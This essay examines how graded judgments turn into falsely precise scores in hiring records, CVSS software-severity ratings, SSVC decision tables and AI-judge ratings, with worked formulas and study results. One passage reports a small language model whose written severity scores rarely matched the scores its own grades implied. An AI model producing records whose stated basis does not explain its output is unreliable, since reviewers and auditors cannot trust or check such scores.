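# False precision in AI decision records: how contestable judgments become scores

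## From a graded judgment to a number in a record

A decision record stores one decision's inputs, scores, rules, outcome and any human review. When software screens a job application or a security team ranks a software flaw, the record often includes a number, such as a match score of 78 for the application or a severity of 9.8 for the flaw. Many of these numbers began as graded judgments, which are assessments in ordered categories such as weak, fair, good and excellent. Two competent people can disagree about whether a cover letter is fair or good, and each can give reasons. By the time the judgment has become a 78, those reasons are usually missing, so the score is harder to dispute. Reviewers may also defer to the number over other evidence, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

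False precision means that a number is more exact than the judgment or evidence behind it supports. The familiar kind is too many decimal places. Decision records also have a less visible kind, because anyone who turns grades into numbers has to decide how far apart the grades are, and the grader usually never said.

### Five steps from judgment to decision

In a hypothetical hiring case, a recruiter reads applications for a support job, and each record ends with a total and the word "advance" or "reject". Five things happen between reading an application and recording that result.

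The recruiter starts by choosing criteria, say experience, writing and teamwork. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework by Adcock and Collier with four levels: the background concept with all its possible meanings, the definition someone settles on, the scoring procedure, and the scores. Most of the argument about what "teamwork" means takes place between the concept and the definition. A record that begins with the scoring procedure omits that argument and everything the recruiter decided not to count.

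The recruiter then grades the applicant by picking a category for each criterion, without stating what the applicant is being compared with. "Good" could mean good compared with this week's other applicants, good compared with the people who already hold the job, or a match to a written description. The same thing happens with AI judges, which are language models that grade text. Chehbouni and colleagues found studies grading the fluency of summaries from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, all against a benchmark whose human graders had used 1 to 5 and had looked at five summaries side by side.

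The third step is coding, which replaces the words with numbers. A footnote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) has an example from a study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. Dawes needed a number for how selective each applicant's college had been, and used a published guide that sorted colleges into verbal categories. Dawes gave 6 points to "most selective", 5 to "highly selective", 4 to "very selective" with a plus sign, 3 to "very selective" without one, and 2 to "selective". The plus sign is therefore worth as much as the step from "highly" to "most". Colleges that the guide did not mention got 1, which is a guess, though perhaps a fair one. Dawes printed the rule, so readers can at least object to it.

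The recruiter (or more likely the software) next combines the codes, usually by adding or averaging. Addition lets a strength on one criterion offset a weakness on another at a fixed rate, even if the job is one where excellent writing shouldn't make up for poor teamwork. Dawes also notes that it would be nonsense to give equal weights to a graduate admissions test, where plausible applicants score between 500 and 800, and a grade average between 3.0 and 4.0 without first putting both on a common scale.

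Last, someone sets a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. The threshold reflects a judgment about whether it is worse to reject someone who would have done well or to advance someone who will not. It also attaches consequences to small differences that had none before. If the threshold is 65, applicants scoring 64.9 and 65.1 get opposite outcomes.

### What order alone allows

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its 19 members ended about as far apart as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed to resolve the disagreement by calling any rule-governed assignment of numerals to things "measurement" and then asking what kind of scale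 the rule produces.

Inches and centimeters are equally legitimate ways to record a length, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) notes, so conclusions about length should not depend on which unit a person used. Stevens sorted scales by how much their numbers can be recoded and still represent the same facts.

| Scale | What the user must be able to establish | Recoding that does no harm | Statistics it adds | Example |
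|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Counts, most common value | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Anything that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation (spread relative to the mean) | Length, weight |

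Weak, fair, good and excellent form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the grades but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose the recruiter grades applicant A excellent, fair and weak on the three criteria, and applicant B good, good and fair. Here are their totals under two codings that keep the order of the grades.

| Codes for weak, fair, good, excellent | Applicant A | Applicant B | Higher total |
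|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | A |

The recruiter's opinion of the two applicants is the same in both rows. A little algebra shows where the result comes from. Write $w$, $f$, $g$ and $e$ for the codes of the four grades. A's total is $e + f + w$ and B's is $2g + f$. The $f$ cancels, and A wins exactly when

$$e - g > g - w.$$

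In words, A wins if the single step from good to excellent is bigger than the whole distance from weak to good. That is a substantive claim about how much an excellent employee is worth, and a reasonable recruiter could come down on either side of it. Nobody asked. (With codes of 1, 2, 3 and 5 the applicants tie at 8.)

The median, the middle of the three grades, does not have this problem. A's median is fair and B's is good, so B stays ahead under every coding that respects the order. For this reason, Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales but not means. But the median doesn't reflect A's one excellent grade, and using it still assumes that "good" in writing and "good" in teamwork are the same level.

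Software tends to make scores look even more precise by rescaling them. Under the first coding, B's 8 out of a possible 12 becomes 66.7 on a scale of 100, and A's 7 becomes 58.3. Three criteria with four grades each can produce only ten different totals, so the decimal place adds no information. Twelve different sets of grades add up to 8, including "excellent, good, weak" and "good, good, fair", which would fit rather different people. Anyone who later opens a record containing only 66.7 cannot tell which of the twelve the recruiter meant.

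Stevens conceded that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal and, strictly speaking, should not be averaged. He also acknowledged that people average them anyway with fruitful results, which he called "a kind of pragmatic sanction". But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the gaps between points on the scale are unequal. In the hiring case, nobody knows how unequal the gaps are, so the size of the error is also unknown.

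### Precision, accuracy, reliability, validity, calibration

A score can be good in one respect and useless in another, and five words keep the respects apart.

*Precision* here means how finely someone states a number. A driver whose speedometer reads 60 miles per hour can convert that to 96.56064 kilometers per hour, but the reading justifies only about 97. In laboratory work, the word often means how closely repeated measurements agree, which in this subject falls under reliability. *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth. A bathroom scale that shows 72.4 kilograms for someone who weighs 70 is precise but inaccurate.

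*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent gradings of the same thing agree. If two recruiters grade the same hundred letters and pick the same category for ninety, their grading is fairly reliable, even if both are too generous. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A tape measure gives reliable and accurate heights, but they would be an invalid basis for hiring teachers. Chehbouni and colleagues, again following Adcock and Collier, link random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. Averaging more gradings of the same kind can therefore reduce random error but not systematic error.

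*Calibration* is agreement between scores and what they are supposed to measure. The word also refers to adjusting scores to improve that agreement. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. If the forecaster halved every probability, the days would stay in the same order from least to most likely to have rain, but the forecasts would no longer be calibrated. Good ranking therefore does not show that scores are well calibrated.

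### Whether there is a quantity to measure

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued that there may be no definite distance between grades such as "good" and "excellent". This is a more radical problem than the one the recoding example seems to show, which is that the distance exists but the recruiter doesn't know it.

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) starts with what makes length a quantity. Any two different lengths differ by a third length. Lengths also add. If a rod exactly spans two shorter rods laid end to end, it will still span them when their order is reversed, and we can check this directly with three rods. Temperature and density do not add when things are laid side by side, so the evidence that they are quantities is indirect. The claim that an attribute is a quantity is a hypothesis that could be false. Michell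 concludes that scientists who want to measure an attribute must first find out whether it is a quantity, and only then build instruments for it.

On this account, psychology skipped ahead to developing instruments. Michell particularly blames Stevens's definition, under which anyone who assigns numerals by a rule is measuring. Michell found 44 books in one university's psychology library that defined measurement. Thirty-nine used some version of Stevens's definition, and none came close to the one used in physics, where measuring means estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit.

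A decade later, Michell (2008) sharpened the charge. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* argues that the field of mental testing accepts its central hypothesis, that mental traits are quantities, without a serious test and hardly notices that it is a hypothesis. Some defenders answered that researchers routinely check how well modern test models fit the data. These models, called item response models, treat the chance of a correct answer as a function of a person's level on some hidden trait, and the defenders argued that they would fit worse if the trait weren't a quantity. Michell replies that test builders usually throw out the questions that fit badly, so a good fit at the end is weak evidence about the trait. That seems right, though it shows only that the hypothesis is untested, not that it is false. Michell's demand is modest. A psychologist could escape the charge by writing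 that the quantity assumption is provisional and that someone should investigate it.

Statisticians attacked Stevens from the opposite side, arguing that his rules forbade too much. Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, tells of a professor who sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that theirs are too low. Shirt numbers are mere labels, so by Stevens's rules no one may average them. A statistician averages them anyway, and when the professor protests, he replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The machine's stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers have a mean of 50.3. A gap of that size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, whatever the shape of the distribution, so he concludes that someone has tampered with the machine.

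Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that scale type depends on the question. They describe a party where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets and number 126 won. One guest used the number as a label when she compared it with her own ticket, then as a count when she remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people. Velleman and Wilkinson also object that strict rules waste information. Readings from a slightly miscalibrated instrument fail the test for an interval scale, but reducing them to ranks would discard nearly everything the instrument recorded. They recommend starting with the question, doing the analysis, and then checking whether the conclusion needs a kind of scale that the data could plausibly have.

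Lord's story is a weaker objection to Stevens than it first appears. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, point out that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players whom the numbers label. They argue that the average measures the machine's bias on an interval scale, so the calculation obeys Stevens's rule. They also describe what goes wrong when the rule is broken. Squaring a set of ordinal test scores keeps every child in the same rank, but it can make a significant difference between boys and girls appear or disappear.

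For decision records, the two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. Suppose a manager wants to know whether the recruiter has become stricter since March. A marked fall in the average code is good evidence that something changed, for Lord's reason, and the true gaps between grades hardly matter. But whether A is a better applicant than B is a question about the applicants themselves, and the answer changes with the coding. Velleman and Wilkinson's final check would reveal this, since "B is better" holds only if the step from good to excellent is smaller than the step from weak to good, and someone would have to defend that assumption.

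### The case for simple formulas

Even so, most of the evidence suggests that a recruiter who discards the arithmetic and relies on an overall impression will do worse.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared expert predictions with statistical formulas given the same information, and found that the formulas did better. Dawes, writing 25 years later, could find no study in which the experts had predicted better. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit past data, but Dawes showed that "improper" models, whose weights are chosen by intuition, set equal, or even drawn at random with the right sign, can also predict better than experts.

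Faculty members at Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). An equal weighting of test score, undergraduate grades and the coded selectivity of the college correlated .48. The committee's figure is uncertain because a change in its rating scale left only 23 students for the comparison, but equal weighting also did better in other studies that Dawes collected. Eighty graduate students at the University of Illinois tried to predict other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each. Their average correlation was .33, compared with .60 for equal weighting. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using a personality test, and their average correlation was .28, compared with .34 for equal weighting.

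Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at and coding it, but bad at combining it. In the clearest case, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a set of features, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had coded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them. This supports a specific kind of scoring, in which experts grade the features and a formula combines the grades.

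Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behavior and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinical judgment on average. But mechanical methods were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Formulas can also separate questions that people tend to combine. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the two sides of the dispute argued for or against particular bullets. Dawes recounts how the researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should accomplish, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet only on those criteria, which were its ability to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The top-scoring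 bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. A reader of that decision can find the weights and dispute them, which would not be possible with a committee's general impression.

Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter is compatible with the hiring example, where a change of coding reversed the result, because his finding concerns correlations across whole groups. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated and equally spread out, the totals $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at .80, and either will sort a large group about equally well. But if the scores follow the usual bell curve, about one pair of people in five changes order when one total replaces the other. This matters little to a university concerned with its average intake, but a decision record concerns one person, who may be in one of those pairs.

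A fixed threshold requires more than a good ranking. Critics told Dawes that correlation ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others, and he replied that most social choices consist of picking the best few from a list, which requires only a good ranking. A ranking is enough to fill twenty places from two hundred applicants, but if software rejects everyone who scores below 65 all year round, a 65 has to mean the same thing in March and in October.

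### Scores with an outcome and scores without one

Every result in Meehl's and Dawes's favor depends on comparing predictions with outcomes. In one study that Dawes discusses, loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and got 74% right. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were 80% correct. Anyone can check which method was more accurate by counting the correct predictions after three years. Even a badly coded and oddly weighted score of this sort can earn trust, because people can use the outcomes to measure how often it is wrong and recalibrate it.

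"Fit", "quality" and "potential" have no measurable outcome to check a score against. Dawes wrote that an admissions committee would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well and which would take at least 20 years to show. He still recommended a formula, because people know roughly which qualities count in an applicant's favor. That is sensible advice, and a formula will at least treat identical files identically. But the evidence that formulas beat judges comes from cases with a measurable outcome, so applying it to cases without one is an argument by analogy.

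Many scores predict something less definite than a bankruptcy but more definite than a "fit". The outcome in the Oregon study was an average of professors' ratings, which ran from 5 for outstanding students down to 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. The formula therefore predicted what the faculty would later think of a student, which matters for the student's career but is not the same as how good the student was. Outcome data can also be one-sided, since a university learns how its admitted students turn out but seldom learns about the ones it rejected. Sometimes the prediction helps to produce the outcome, as in Dawes's example of a waiter who expects a poor tip from a table, gives it less attention, and gets a poor tip.

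When there is no outcome to check a score against, people usually check whether it agrees with other graders' scores. Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity when the comparison is with an already accepted measure, and they stress that the accepted measure may itself be unsound. For example, if ten recruiters all mistake confidence for competence, their scores will agree closely but won't reliably measure competence.

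A record that keeps only the total loses more when no later event can test the score. If a bankruptcy score has lost the grades behind it, an auditor can still compare it with what happened to the firms. But no later event will show that an applicant's fit was 71 and not 78, so the auditor can check that score only against the application, the grades and the recruiter's reasons. If the record left these out, the auditor can't check the score at all.

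## A public formula: severity scores for software flaws

Software security has gone further than most fields in preserving the grades that produce its scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight graded judgments about a software flaw into a severity score from 0.0 to 10.0. The weights and formula are public, and the grades normally accompany the score in a short code called a vector string. FIRST, a US-based non-profit, maintains the system, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes scores for known flaws. Outsiders can therefore recalculate a score and dispute a single grade, though someone still had to choose the numerical distances between grades.

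### From eight grades to 9.8

Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four are about how hard the flaw is to exploit, and three are about the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, is whether an attack can harm components outside the flawed component's security authority.

| Question | Grades and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
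| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for low and high if scope is changed) |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (one grade each) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Scope | Unchanged or changed (selects the formula) |

The formula, set out in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, first combines the three damage weights $C$, $I$ and $A$:

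$$D = 1 - (1 - C)(1 - I)(1 - A)$$

If scope is unchanged, impact is $6.42 \times D$. If scope is changed, it is $7.52(D - 0.029) - 3.25(D - 0.02)^{15}$. The other four weights multiply together:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times \text{vector} \times \text{complexity} \times \text{privileges} \times \text{interaction}$$

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A changed scope multiplies the sum by 1.08 before the cap. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

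In this example, an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by a user. The damage is high on all three counts, and scope is unchanged.

$$D = 1 - 0.44^3 = 0.9148, \qquad \text{Impact} = 6.42 \times 0.9148 = 5.873$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 3.887$$

The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or higher count as "critical", 7.0 to 8.9 as "high", and 4.0 to 6.9 as "medium".

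Changing the complexity grade from low to high lowers exploitability to 2.221, the sum to 8.094, and the score to 8.1, which is rated "high". Complexity is low if an attacker can attack at will and high if doing so requires preparation or extra knowledge. When an analyst is unsure which grade applies, the choice determines whether the flaw is rated critical or high.

The same hesitation affects the score much less if the attacker has to touch the machine. The two complexity grades then give 6.8 and 6.4, a difference of 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 over a network. The difference shrinks because the formula multiplies the weights. That may be reasonable, but the analyst grading complexity never expressed a view on it.

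The eight questions allow 2,592 combinations of answers, but there are only 101 possible scores. On average, more than 25 combinations share each score, so a reader who has the score without the vector string usually can't work out the answers.

### Where the weights came from

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how FIRST's CVSS working group built the formula in 2014 and 2015. Members assigned a severity level to each flaw in a set of real ones, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put every flaw in the score range for its level. They found no equation that did this exactly, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the range. The group did not publish enough information for anyone to repeat the exercise.

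Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) criticized the result in 2018. They argued that the grades are ordinal, yet the formula treats them as amounts and even equates amounts of unrelated things, such as complexity and confidentiality. They found no empirical or theoretical justification for the weights or the equation. Mell and colleagues quote the SEI researchers' parody of the method, "faster + fastest = 6". According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, the SEI researchers also complained that too many organizations treat the base score as a measure of their own risk, although FIRST describes it as a measure of severity only.

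Jonathan Spring, who led that critique, also co-wrote the best reply to it. In it, Mell and colleagues concede that the arithmetic is invalid for most purposes, but argue that it is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. In that case, the formula is a black box, to be judged by whether it ranks flaws as experts would.

The researchers took the 66 combinations of grades that cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. Twelve experts from the working group compared pairs of combinations, judging whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one. The researchers then looked for scores that followed the merged ranking and stayed as close as possible to the CVSS scores. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by at most 0.40, and 65 of the 66 combinations fell in the same severity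 band in both.

This is good evidence that the formula orders common flaws roughly as its maintainers would. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the gaps between them. The experts never supplied a number, and the researchers looked for the scale nearest to CVSS among all those that fit the experts' ranking. An average distance of 0.13 therefore doesn't mean that a score of 9.8 is accurate to within 0.13. The study also didn't check the other 2,430 combinations that do some damage.

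The 0.5 points in the specification can be misread in a similar way. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) treats them as a margin of error and concludes that an 8.9 is 60% high and 40% critical. Mell and colleagues rule out this interpretation a year later. The 0.5 is the furthest any hand-rated flaw fell outside its intended range, so it does not measure the error in a particular 8.9.

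### The same flaw in different hands

The discussion so far takes the grades as given. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) examined whether practitioners give the same flaw the same grades. They surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for 6.5 years on average. Each person graded four cases from a pool of eight. The researchers focused on three questions that experienced users had called troublesome, so the results show how much people disagree in common but difficult cases, and probably overstate disagreement for CVSS as a whole.

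Participants agreed least about scope. One wrote that if you ask ten people about it, "you get 10 coin tosses". For each of the five flaws on which the researchers examined scope, around 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Agreement was close to zero on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Participants also disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code on a web page and the code runs for anyone who visits. The official guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

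The table shows how the two disputed answers change the severity score. The other grades stay at values typical of cross-site scripting (network attack, low complexity, no privileges required, low damage to confidentiality and integrity, and none to availability).

| User interaction | Scope | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Unchanged | 5.4 | Medium |
| Required | Changed | 6.1 | Medium |
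| None | Unchanged | 6.5 | Medium |
| None | Changed | 7.2 | High |

The official guidance leads to the second row. If the participants' answers to the two questions were unrelated, only about a quarter of participants would have reached that row.

Even measuring the disagreement requires deciding how far apart the grades are. On a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, participants split 60 to 40 between "local" and "network", and the agreement coefficient was 0.21. On a flaw that lets an attacker intercept traffic, about 60% chose "network" and nearly 30% "adjacent", and the coefficient was 0.75. The second coefficient is higher because the measure treats the grades as equally spaced, so neighboring answers count as near-agreement. But in the CVSS formula's weights, "network" is 0.30 away from "local" and 0.23 away from "adjacent", so the second split affects the score almost as much as the first.

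Nine months later, 59 of the participants graded two of their original cases again, and 68% of this group changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated gradings, 51 were in a different severity band. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people followed the official guidance. People who consulted the documentation while grading did better, but 30% of participants had never read it.

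One comment is more worrying than the percentages because it describes choosing the score first and then the grades to produce it. A participant who thought a minor weakness deserved a low score got one by "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector". Someone who later inspected the vector string would find it complete and the score correctly calculated, with no sign that nobody had actually judged the attack vector to be physical.

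### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, drops the weights and the equation. Its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of grades into 270 groups. Experts compared representative combinations from the groups, which produced an order from least to most severe, and decided where in that order each severity band should begin. The designers then spread the groups in each band across that band's scores. All the critical groups, for example, share the range from 9.0 to 10.0. Interpolation shifts scores slightly within a group, so changing one grade can still change the score.

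The order now rests on explicit comparisons between whole flaws, which answers the part of the SEI's critique about arithmetic on ordinal grades. Nobody has to defend 0.62 as the value of "adjacent". The gaps between scores are still set by convention, because they depend on how many groups have to fit into a band. The designers also intended the interpolation to move a score by no more than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so two flaws can differ in the last digit even when the experts couldn't tell which was more severe.

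Two of the questions that divided Wunder's participants have also changed. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists three grades for user interaction (none, passive and active), so an ordinary page visit has its own grade. Separate damage grades for the vulnerable system and for subsequent systems replace scope. That looks like an improvement, but the survey tested version 3.1, so it can't show whether people now agree more.

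According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score uses worst-case assumptions about current threats and local conditions until someone supplies better information. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether an analyst judged the threat to be at its worst or never assessed it.

### The case for a shared vector

Most of Wunder's participants knew that CVSS scores vary between people, and most still found the system useful. Several valued it as a common language for telling customers how serious a flaw is. One liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

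That preference is defensible, because the vector string lets two people find the exact grade on which they differ. If a supplier publishes 8.1 and a customer calculates 9.8, they can see that they disagree about attack complexity and argue about that. Two people who disagree about a hiring score of 78 can't trace their disagreement this way.

The vector string records the grades but not the reasons for them. The grader may be unfamiliar with the software, so a reader who wants to weigh the grades needs to know who assigned them. *CVSS is dead to us*, a post by the maintainer of a widely used internet transfer tool, explains that an outside body adds a score when a flaw's entry in the public catalogue has none. The NVD used to do this, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does.

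### Deciding without a score

The SEI's alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), turns graded answers into an action without calculating a number. "Decisions are not numbers," Spring and colleagues write. An analyst answers a few questions by choosing from ordered categories, and a published table gives the outcome for each combination of answers: defer, fix on schedule, fix out of cycle (ahead of the usual updates), or fix immediately. Suppliers who write patches and organizations that install them use different tables. The tables are often drawn as decision trees, though CERT/CC's *Understanding SSVC* notes that the tree is only one way to display them.

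Spring and colleagues work through a flaw in an insulin pump that lets an attacker record and replay wireless commands, from the position of a fictional hospital:

1. *Exploitation.* The analyst finds no published attack, but the method is standard, so the grade is "proof of concept".
2. *Exposure.* An attacker nearly always has to be near the patient, so the grade is "small", although a phone app makes "controlled" arguable.
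3. *Mission impact.* One essential function of the hospital would fail while most others continued.
4. *Safety impact.* An overdose could kill within hours, but the analyst assumes adequate monitoring and chooses "hazardous" over "catastrophic".

Under SSVC, the pump flaw should be fixed out of cycle, although the NVD scores it 5.3, "medium". A flaw in a treasury management program scored 8.8, but under SSVC it should be fixed on the ordinary schedule. A team working down the list of CVSS scores would have patched the treasury program first.

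Even without a number, analysts often disagreed. In a pilot of the first version, six analysts graded nine flaws, both as suppliers and as installers. Agreement on the final outcome was 0.23 for suppliers and 0.30 for installers, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 on exploitation, which an analyst can look up, and 0.12 on safety impact. Five of the six analysts had helped write the system, which probably raised the figures. The team later revised several definitions.

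CVSS could also be written as a table, and Spring and colleagues print part of one. SSVC tables are smaller, typically 30 to 100 rows, so a hospital that thinks one row is wrong can change that row. Changing one CVSS weight changes the scores of hundreds of combinations. In the pilot, SSVC analysts also wrote down the evidence for each answer, so a later reader could see that rating exposure "small" was a close call. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* page offers a calculator that exports the decision as a file.

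### Language models as graders

New flaws arrive faster than people can grade them, and researchers have tried using language models to do the grading. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and Deans, 2025) tested models from five families on more than 31,000 recent flaw descriptions. The models beat a baseline by a wide margin on availability, but only modestly on attack complexity, the grade that separated 9.8 from 8.1. Many descriptions were ambiguous or left out necessary context, which led to systematic errors.

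Other comparisons suggest that different grades are hard. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a study by Marchiori and colleagues that compared seven language models with conventional classifiers trained on labeled flaws. The language models did better on attack vector and complexity, while the classifiers did better on all three kinds of damage. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since a model can improve little on a baseline and still outperform a weaker classifier.

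Training on past gradings makes a model much better at matching official severity labels. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a small model without such training wrote the official severity label for 20.8% of 2,000 flaws. Calculating the severity from the model's own grades raised the share to 43.5%. After training, it was 69.6%, compared with 65.3% for a much simpler method based on word frequencies.

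The untrained model also wrote out both a vector and a score, but the score matched the one its vector implied in only 3.4% of cases. Poor arithmetic may partly explain this. But the written scores differed from the official ones by 1.58 points on average, while scores correctly calculated from the model's grades differed by 2.08, so the model apparently guessed the score separately. A record containing both would look like a CVSS assessment, but the grades would not explain the score. Software can prevent the mismatch by calculating the score from the grades, though the recorded score would then be less accurate on average.

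Agreement with the official grade is also an awkward target when practitioners disagree so much. A model that reproduces the NVD's answers on scope is useful for consistency, but that doesn't settle who is right. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of reports that outside researchers submit for rewards, compares models' grades with those agreed when staff reviewed each report. It recalculates each score from the model's own grades to separate bad arithmetic from bad judgment. One report omitted who calls the vulnerable function, so the attack vector could be read either way, and some models chose the opposite reading from the reviewers. CVSS has four grades for attack vector, and none of them indicates that the report lacks the information needed to choose.

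## An AI judge that ranks well and scores on the wrong scale

A CVSS score comes with the grades used to calculate it, so an outsider can recalculate it. Most scores from AI judges have no such grades. The model reads an essay or another model's answer and gives it a score, such as 7. Anyone who doubts the score can only ask the model again or compare it with human judgments. The usual comparison checks whether the judge ranks responses in the same order as people do. In 2026, several audits found judges that ranked responses reasonably well but scored them far above or below human graders.

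### How a judge arrives at a number

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) includes two typical prompts. In both, the model takes the role of a worker in a certain occupation, reads a task and a colleague's response, and predicts how a manager would view the response on a scale from 1 to 9. A rubric describes each number. For example, a 6 means the response needs minor edits, and a 7 means it is just good enough to use as is. With one prompt, the model sees a single response and gives a long list of survey answers, including the manager's view. With the other, it sees all the responses to a task together (usually five) and a worked example with real ratings, and predicts only the manager's view.

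Other content in the prompt can also change the score. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) gave six judges answers known to be correct. The judges rated them 4 or 5 out of 5 in 73.3% of cases, and in 97.5% of cases when the prompt also contained the correct answer. In another test, the judges rated the same answer with and without six other responses to the question, which the researchers had written and attributed to named people. Including those responses raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'.

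The model then has to produce a digit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose the probabilities are 10% for "6", 50% for "7" and 40% for "8". At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely digit, 7. At temperature 1, it picks according to the probabilities, so about four runs in ten give an 8.

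Decimals can come from averaging those probabilities. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, multiply each score $n$ on a ten-point scale by its probability $p(n)$ and add up the results:

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{10} n \, p(n)$$

In the example, $S = 0.6 + 3.5 + 3.2 = 7.3$. But a judge with a 66% probability on 9 and 34% on 4 also gets 7.3, although it is split between a very good grade and a poor one. Ten runs that gave seven 7s and three 8s would also average 7.3. A record that holds only 7.3 doesn't distinguish these cases. Girrbach and colleagues also tried asking whether a response is good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of those scores were close to 0 or 1.

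The extra digits carry some information because they break ties, which are common among printed scores. On a five-point scale, one Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the response GPT-4 judged better a higher printed score in 50.1% of pairs and a higher or equal score in 92.6%, so more than 40% of the pairs were ties. Probability-weighted scores picked the better response up to five percentage points more often than printed scores did. This improves the ranking, but treating 7.3 as an amount still assumes that the grades are equally spaced, as the recruiter's total does.

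### The paralegal's five summaries

In Lyu and Thompson's example, a worker with paralegal experience rates five AI-drafted case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. An AI judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order. But if a summary needs a 7 to be acceptable for use without changes, three qualify by the worker's ratings and none by the judge's.

This case involves three kinds of validity. *Ordinal validity* means identifying which response is better, and the judge has it in full. *Cardinal validity* means measuring how good each response is, which requires scores with the right level and spread. *Aggregate validity* means that average scores for whole tasks or occupations agree with the workers' averages.

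Good ordering can't guarantee the other two. Take any scores $x$ for the responses to one task and replace them with

$$x' = ax + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

The order within the task stays the same, and a suitable $b$ can give the task any average. Choosing $b$ separately for each task can put the tasks in any order. A scale from 1 to 9 limits these shifts, but the paralegal example fits within it.

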